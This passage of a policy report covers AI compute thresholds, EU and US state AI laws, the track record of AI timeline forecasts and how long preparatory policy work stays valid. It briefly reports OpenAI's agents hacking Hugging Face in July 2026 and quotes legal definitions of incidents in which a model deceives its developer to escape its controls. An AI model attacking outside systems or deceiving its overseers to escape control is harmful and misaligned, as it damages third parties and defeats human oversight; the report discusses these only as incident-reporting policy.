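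Capability also comes increasingly from inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Those repeated attempts can turn a failure into a success, but they take a tiny fraction of the computation used in training and don't count towards the threshold.

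*Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with 10²⁴ might match it by reasoning for longer or sampling many answers. It also compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Even the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold leaves inference as an open problem. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging one.

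The European threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a protein model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, because the Act lets the Commission designate models based on their capabilities or impact. The US order handled this case better because it had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would probably have covered ESM3.

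Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding models to examine more closely. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the threshold and the measure it uses. They cite the AI Act as an example, because its other criteria include test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model the threshold misses. But these alternatives need work before officials can use them consistently, and the note that LexisNexis described listed the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone.

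### Late standards and new powers

The AI Act left the details of its chapter on general-purpose AI to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the code's safety chapter has each signatory write a framework that sets out how it will identify systemic risks, which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do about risks it won't accept. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

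This approach names no training technique, so a new one doesn't make it obsolete, but companies have to work out what the general wording requires of them. One of the code's commitments is to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still addressing how to interpret that commitment. The study distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, and it includes a checklist for companies. Such advice is much easier to update than a law.

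The high-risk rules, which were central to the 2021 proposal, have had more trouble. Companies were due to start complying on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law took effect and moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, which were supposed to show companies how to comply, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

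The delay is therefore poor evidence that AI outgrew the duties themselves. It fits better with Ojanen and colleagues' finding that European specialists emphasize implementation. Raposo (2026) is more critical in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and do little more than give the EU extra time.

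Some of the changes are substantive. A system counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of certain products. The EU feared that the original definition of that term was too broad, so the new one excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning.

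The amendment that owes most to changes in AI bans systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The legislators explained that such systems had become widespread since they adopted the Act. The Act's list of banned practices was then two years old. Like the protocol on blinding lasers, the ban is worded to cover the result and not the method. It applies to systems designed to make such material, and to systems that foreseeably can make it and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard can rise without another amendment.

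The Omnibus left the chapter on general-purpose AI almost unchanged. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, a year after the chapter's duties began to apply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

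The unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but doesn't give a figure.

### Five American attempts

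President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order covered models still in training, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, before the public knew of any model above its main threshold. xAI released Grok-3 four weeks later. A better threshold would not have saved the order, because it failed due to the new president's opposition.

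By then California had tried a much stronger approach. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

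The laws that followed kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped the limit on release.

| Measure | Who it covers | Limit on release | Published safety plan | Outside audit | Incident reports | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ in biology | No | No, private reports to the government | No | No | No |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million to train | Yes | Yes | Yearly | Within 72 hours | Yes |
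| SB 53, California, 2025 | Models above 10²⁶; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | No | Yes | No | Within 15 days | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in 2026 | As in SB 53 | No | Yes | No | Within 72 hours | No |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | As in SB 53 | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yes |

New York retreated as California had, but within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

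The audit requirement fared better. California dropped it after the veto and New York never adopted it, but Illinois included it in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, less than two years after the veto (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois version is limited, though. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, the auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own safety plan require, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

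All three states followed the California report's advice on transparency and incident reports, and two followed it on whistleblowers, but they followed its advice on whom to cover much less closely. They relied on training compute combined with a measure of company size. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against standard measures of company size because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Revenue is easier to check than training compute, and a revenue test spares start-ups. But a company with little revenue and a very capable model only has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, and doesn't have to publish a safety plan.

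The states did update how they count computing operations. The Illinois text and SB 53 both include the operations a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after the original training run. This matters because companies now put much more of their effort into those later stages. The count still excludes operations used for inference.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold starting in 2027. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. The recommendations are annual and start by January 1, 2027. The first report that may recommend updates to the Illinois law is due on January 1, 2029. If training compute kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the largest training runs would by then be about 45 times as large as when Pritzker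 signed the law.

Lawyers disagree about what the three states' laws amount to. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, since the laws share a template and the large developers operate in all three states. Illinois lawmakers estimated that those states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The shared template helps companies, but it also means that any flaw in the common definitions applies in all three states. All three laws let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

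### What needed repair and what has not

The provisions that legislators have rewritten, or that experts want them to rewrite, depend on conditions at the time the law was drafted. They include the compute thresholds, the definition of a safety component, the list of banned practices and the start dates. The duties to publish a safety plan, report incidents and protect whistleblowers have not needed similar changes. Most of these duties appeared in SB 1047 and reappeared in its successors with fairly small changes, such as a different deadline for reporting incidents.

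In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht argues that the drafters of the AI Act aimed first at finished products, then at large models, and that the technology moved on each time, most recently towards inference. He thinks SB 1047 would have had the same problem. Transparency rules survive such shifts because they depend less on how AI works. Leicht doubts that they are enough, because a government that wants to do more than observe will eventually have to regulate the technical details. He also thinks it is bad politics to call AI an enormous danger and then ask only for disclosure.

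These duties may also have lasted because they have been easy for companies to meet. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. Several of the largest had published safety policies before any law required one. Companies have less reason to fight for the repeal of a duty they were already carrying out, whether or not it improves safety.

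The record is also very short. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois won't require safety plans or audits until a year later. The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for four months. The EU's high-risk duties looked stable for most of the two years after the Act became law, but the EU postponed them shortly before companies had to comply.

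OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, days before the Commission's powers began, and the event already raises doubts about the incident reports. The Illinois text recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and SB 53 defines the term in nearly the same way. Two kinds require a death or injury, one from tampering with a model and the other from loss of control over it. The third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

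A hack that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion would count only if it fit the last description, and lawyers could argue at length over whether it did. People trying to prevent a worse event have the greatest need to hear about one like this. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but the definition leaves out most near misses involving AI.

The narrow definition does follow part of the California report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that useful reports would not get lost among trivial ones. They also suggested that lawmakers consider letting the agency that receives the reports widen the definition as it learns. The Illinois law lets its agency recommend a wider definition but not adopt one, so a team that wants near misses included will have to persuade the legislature to amend the law.

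## How well can the arrival of a capability be forecast?

A legislature that sets a compute threshold is guessing how fast AI will change, and so is a policy team that puts off planning for automated research until a bill has passed. Forecasters put numbers on these guesses. Their long-range forecasts differ by decades, but enough of their short-range forecasts have resolved since 2025 to show how they tend to be wrong.

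### Reading a distribution

A careful timeline forecast spreads probability over many years. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the capability has a 50% chance of having arrived. The *80% interval* leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. The *mode*, the single most likely year, usually comes before the median, because a capability can't arrive before today but could take a century.

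Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives Oxford researcher Toby Ord's probability distribution for when "transformative AI" will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. His median was still 2038 in July.

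Ord also worked through the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his interval stretched from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided the probability by US presidential term:

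| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's forecast, early 2026 | The same forecast if nothing has arrived by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | – |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

The last column rescales the remaining 72% to total 100%. A team that planned only for the most likely term would have had about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one, based on the forecast of a man known for predicting short timelines.

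A forecast that names a single year hides its uncertainty. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might overtake people. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. By then many readers had taken the title as a prediction, which is the damage Leicht feared from warnings that name a date.

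### What is supposed to arrive

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second question also involves economic deployment, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A more likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled view.

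The RAND review also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The date a capability first exists matters most for rules on security and dangerous capabilities, because someone can steal or misuse a model before it is on sale.

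*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows how many conditions the definition of a capability can include. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

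Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave this only an 80% chance. A 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption is roughly a 40% chance overall, so the unconditional median is several years later.

### How a date is made, and how far it moves

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a model, simple enough to check by hand, that forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast in August 2026, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂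 19), or 21 months, so the model forecasts the automated coder for May 2028.

The first number, which describes the present, is the weak point. A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 on average. The formula predicts that the automated coder will arrive in spring 2030 if the speed-up is 1.04, and in autumn 2027 if it is 4. Forecasters who agreed on everything else could differ by more than two years because nobody has measured the current speed-up well.

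After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo settled on a median of November 2027 and an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's interval ended in October 2070, forty years after Kokotajlo's, although they share a model and most of their evidence. Kokotajlo was encouraged that three ways of running the model gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says existing views may have influenced those choices.

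These forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with no government holding them back. A team working on laws that could slow AI development is trying to make that assumption false, so it can't treat the forecast date as a prediction of what will happen.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median for AI that matches top experts moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. He then moved his date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. On a podcast in late November, he said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

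Forecasts from larger groups have mostly moved earlier. The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 fourteen months later, and their median for occupations fell from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than most definitions do, which makes its dates earlier.

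A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't predict whether their next revision will be to an earlier or later date. A long run of revisions to earlier dates therefore suggests that these groups were slow to react to new evidence, although one large surprise, such as ChatGPT, could explain several of the revisions.

### Forecasts that have come due

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the most detailed assessment of forecasts for a single year. It covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. They were an unusual group, mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table combines some of their results with forecasts by other groups.

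| Question | Who forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | The 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | The 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | The 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
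| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | The 421 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Panel experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The 421 forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but were off by a factor of two on revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy on next year's benchmark scores therefore doesn't show whose expectations for the 2030s are right.

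Forecasters with better general records did worse on AI. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups over the following period and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

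Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, also scored his own forecast. As a member of the expert panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted. By September 2026 the score was 94%, a level he had expected around 2030. One of his explanations is that progress sped up in 2024 and he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

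These misses are correlated, because a single acceleration in AI progress would raise scores in mathematics, coding and hacking together. Ten forecasts that were too slow may therefore amount to two or three separate errors. Todd also found that some forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

For governance, errors in forecasting public concern may matter as much as errors in forecasting capabilities. The 421 forecasters expected more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. The *AI 2027* team estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists public salience as its largest error, though the team is unsure whether it chose a good measure. Forecasters have thus tended to expect capabilities too late and public alarm too early. A governance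 team that counts on alarm to open a policy window before a capability arrives would be making both errors.

### Accuracy beyond ten years

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2040. The nearest evidence is an analysis of 95 older predictions of human-level AI, which Sarma and colleagues cite. In that small dataset, experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those of predictions that had already failed. Many forecasters also predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing.

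Forecasts in other fields have done somewhat better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and the panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. In computing and communications about 80% had, probably because those forecasts relied on steady trends in the cost of components.

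Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested such trends in 2016 with the past costs of 53 technologies. Simple extrapolation became less accurate over longer periods, but its errors grew at a rate they could calculate, so a forecaster could say how wide the range should be 10 or 20 years out. This works for the price of solar panels, which has decades of data, but less well for AI, where a forecaster may know how quickly a score is rising without knowing what score would amount to automated research.

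Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored political forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Knowledge of a subject can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but only on some questions, and it is hard to tell in advance whether the arrival of AGI is one of them.

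### What 2026 bore out

The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. A year later *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

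AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation of the result could take several years. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and computers have checked it line by line. This happened less than two years after researchers had forecast that it was thirty years away.

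A forecaster whose median was 2054 may still have given 2026 a small chance, so one early arrival does not prove the whole distribution wrong. Proving theorems also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each attempt and the model can learn from the result. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty provides no such check. The proof is strong evidence against forecasts based on the assumption that AI could not produce new ideas in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about when AI will do most jobs.

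General measures rose quickly as well. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161 and rising 15 points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 165 by mid-November, but Epoch AI reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 11. That 13-point gain took about three months and would have taken more than ten at the August rate. One or two strong releases can exceed a trend without changing it, but METR found a similar acceleration in a different kind of data. Using records that OpenAI published in November, METR calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

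METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the expert panel began its spring 2026 survey. Even at the slowest of these rates, doubling every 210 days, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. The expert and public forecasts therefore assumed a sharp slowdown. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

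According to OpenAI's records of its own research, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In May, METR had measured 80% success on software tasks of about three hours, using an older model from a different company. The tasks differ, but the gap supports Epoch AI's caution that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real research. The doubling of OpenAI's success rate in seven months supports the expectation that automation will come soon.

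The evidence from 2026 therefore favours the forecasters who expected fast progress over one or two years, but what happens next is still disputed. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind debated it on a podcast (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They mainly disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress many times over with a fixed supply of computing chips. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Test scores rising on schedule are compatible with both views, because the feedback loop in dispute has not fully started.

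Consistent errors in one direction weaken one of Ord's arguments. He recommends a broad distribution partly because well-informed people disagree and nobody can tell whose judgment is better. Since 2025, forecasters who expected slower progress have been wrong more often, which is a reason to give them less weight on near-term capabilities. But their errors don't justify a narrow distribution, because skill at predicting benchmarks was not correlated with any particular timeline.

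### RAND's review of the methods

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues appeared in April 2026, before most of these results. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked it. They rate the signals that forecasters use by how consistent and independent those signals are. Growth in computing power, investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates get a high rating. The regular relationship between computing power and model performance gets a medium rating, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects get a low one.

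The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates is a little generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models all react to the same product launches, and according to the review, forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can make their errors similar. Models based on computing power also depend on estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which span orders of magnitude. In 2020, one influential model gave a median of about 2050, while a later analysis with updated trends gave about 2030. Few outsiders have tried to reproduce these models or find errors in their code.

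Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should treat forecasts as they treat military contingencies, and prepare for several plausible futures without first agreeing on their probabilities. They warn that many of the preparations in their review "may not mature in time" if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies expect. They therefore recommend starting immediately and favouring actions that are quick to carry out. Favouring quick actions is the more useful advice, because starting sooner does little for a preparation that needs five years if only two are available.

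The review expresses less confidence in triggers. It recommends concrete ones, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Later it questions whether thresholds will prompt a response, because AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. This is a fair objection to relying on officials to notice, but it has less force against a conditional rule, whose duties begin by law when the event occurs.

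### What a team can plan on

Forecasts of AI capabilities one or two years ahead are accurate enough to schedule work by, once corrected for their tendency to predict results too late. If an expert panel's median forecast is that AI will reach a certain test score at the end of 2027, a team should expect that score sooner, perhaps a year sooner, and be ready to use the result by then. It should not apply the same correction to forecasts about public opinion or the wider economy, because recent ones were about right or predicted too much change.

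Forecasts over three to five years are useful for estimating the probability that a piece of work will be finished in time. For example, a training programme for government inspectors might be due to be ready in early 2029. On Ord's distribution, it has about a 90% chance of being ready before transformative AI. Erdil's November figures put the chance that AI has not yet overtaken human experts by then at about 80%, and Kokotajlo's put it below 50%. These events differ, but the numbers are close enough to be useful. Even on the most pessimistic figure, the programme has a substantial chance of being ready in time, and on the most optimistic it has a one-in-ten chance of coming too late. How much weight each case deserves depends on what the work would achieve in it.

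Published forecasts for dates more than ten years away mainly reflect who was asked and how. Ord's median of 2038 and the expert panel's 2050 are both compatible with arrival in 2030 or 2070, so a team can't use either to decide which year to finish a plan. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026, so a plan tied to it would have needed a new schedule before most of the work was done.

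Leading indicators are a better basis for a schedule than any of these dates. For a team worried about automated AI research, the most relevant indicator is the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided, and OpenAI's figures show that a company can measure it. OpenAI currently chooses which tasks to count and when to publish. The three states that have already passed disclosure laws could, with a modest addition, require companies to report this share every quarter, with a fixed definition and an outside check.

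## How long does preparatory work stay valid?

A leading indicator helps a team judge when to bring out a plan, but the plan may be useless by then. The *shelf life* of preparatory work is how long it stays usable before someone has to redo it. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI policy. A researcher could do it by collecting briefs, drafts and plans from, say, 2020 and checking how many an official could still use. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, pandemic planning and AI testing.

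Preparation can fail because the technology turns out differently, as when Congress wrote rules for digital recorders but people copied music on computers instead. It can also fail because the political setting changes, as when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Or a plan can be forgotten when the people who commissioned it leave and their successors don't know it exists. Better drafting helps with technological surprises but not with forgotten plans.

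### How soon medical evidence needs updating

A systematic review collects the trials of a treatment and estimates its overall effect, and doctors may rely on it until new trials change the answer. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) checked 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005 for later evidence that would have justified an update. They counted a review as due for updating if a main result, or any result on deaths, gained or lost statistical significance or changed in size by at least half. New information about harm and other findings that would affect doctors' decisions also counted.

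The median review went out of date after 5.5 years. But 23% needed updating within two years, 15% within one, and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

A constant risk would produce almost the same pattern. If every review had a 12% chance of going out of date each year, 22% would do so within two years and half within 5.5. A review that is still sound after two years is therefore about as likely to last another year as a new one.

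Reviews on heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, and reviews of trials with conflicting results did so at about twice the rate. A brief on AI capabilities has both problems, because the field moves quickly and the studies conflict. At 2.7 times the overall rate, half of such briefs would need updating within about two years. The time may be even shorter, since drug trials take years and AI companies release new models every few months. But when a review needs updating, usually only one important finding is out of date, and the rest may still be useful.

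### A plan for the wrong pandemic

The British government abandoned its national pandemic plan almost as soon as COVID-19 arrived. The official inquiry's first volume, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), explains why. The 2011 plan dealt only with influenza. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of them would die, which in 2020 would have meant 837,500 deaths. It also assumed that the country could not stop a new virus from spreading, so it mostly described how to cope with the deaths rather than how to prevent them.

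Nobody had updated the plan in the nine years since. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh". But its age was only part of the problem. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that preparing for influenza was a smaller mistake than preparing to live with a pandemic's effects. The larger mistake was in the plan from the start, and Hallett doubts that the refresh would have corrected it. Hancock had been responsible for the plan since July 2018 and had reason to blame the people who wrote it, but the inquiry also found the approach badly flawed.

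Politics and neglect also weakened Britain's preparations. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, which showed that Britain's plans were inadequate for a severe one. Ministers discussed the results in February 2017 and set up a board to act on them, but their committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while its staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, Britain had still not fully acted on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons. Hallett adds that the work was already so late that it would have missed its deadline even without Brexit.

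A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) nevertheless claimed that the government had "acted on each" of the 22 recommendations. Both accounts can be strictly true, because starting work on a recommendation counts as acting on it. The products a government has finished are a better guide to how ready it is.

Some of the work did not reach people who could have used it. In 2016 another exercise, Alice, simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. The association that represents local councils learned of it only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive said that councils would have planned differently if they had known how important quarantine might be.

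### What was still usable in 2020

The same troubled programme did finish a draft law. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2023) reproduces a version dated January 21, 2020, which still has a placeholder for the minister's name. One of the draft's opening provisions would let regulators register extra nurses and other health workers in an emergency. An official list of lessons from Exercise Cygnus, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), describes the draft as "the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020". According to the Health Foundation, that act became law on March 25, 64 days after the date on the draft.

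The bill's drafters also had influenza in mind, but unlike the plan, much of the bill did not depend on a particular view of how a disease spreads. Hospitals need extra nurses in a pandemic, for example, whichever virus causes it. However, the draft was at most about three years old, so it is no evidence that a ten-year-old bill would be equally useful.

Legal powers lasted longer. The rules that confined people in England to their homes in March 2020 relied on a public health act of 1984, to which Parliament had added broad powers in 2008. Ministers also had emergency powers that covered pandemics under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. They did not use them, and the Law Society Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation* asks why they passed a new law instead. Regulations under the 2004 act lapse after 30 days and need Parliament's approval within seven. Those safeguards made the power acceptable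 in 2004, but they may have deterred ministers from using it in 2020.

Legal authority can remain useful after the plan it was written for is dropped, as happened in the American bank rescue of 2008. gabsherm traces the rescue to a short proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. The Treasury intended to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, but within two weeks of Congress passing the law on October 3, it announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead. The law allowed this because it defined "troubled assets" very broadly.

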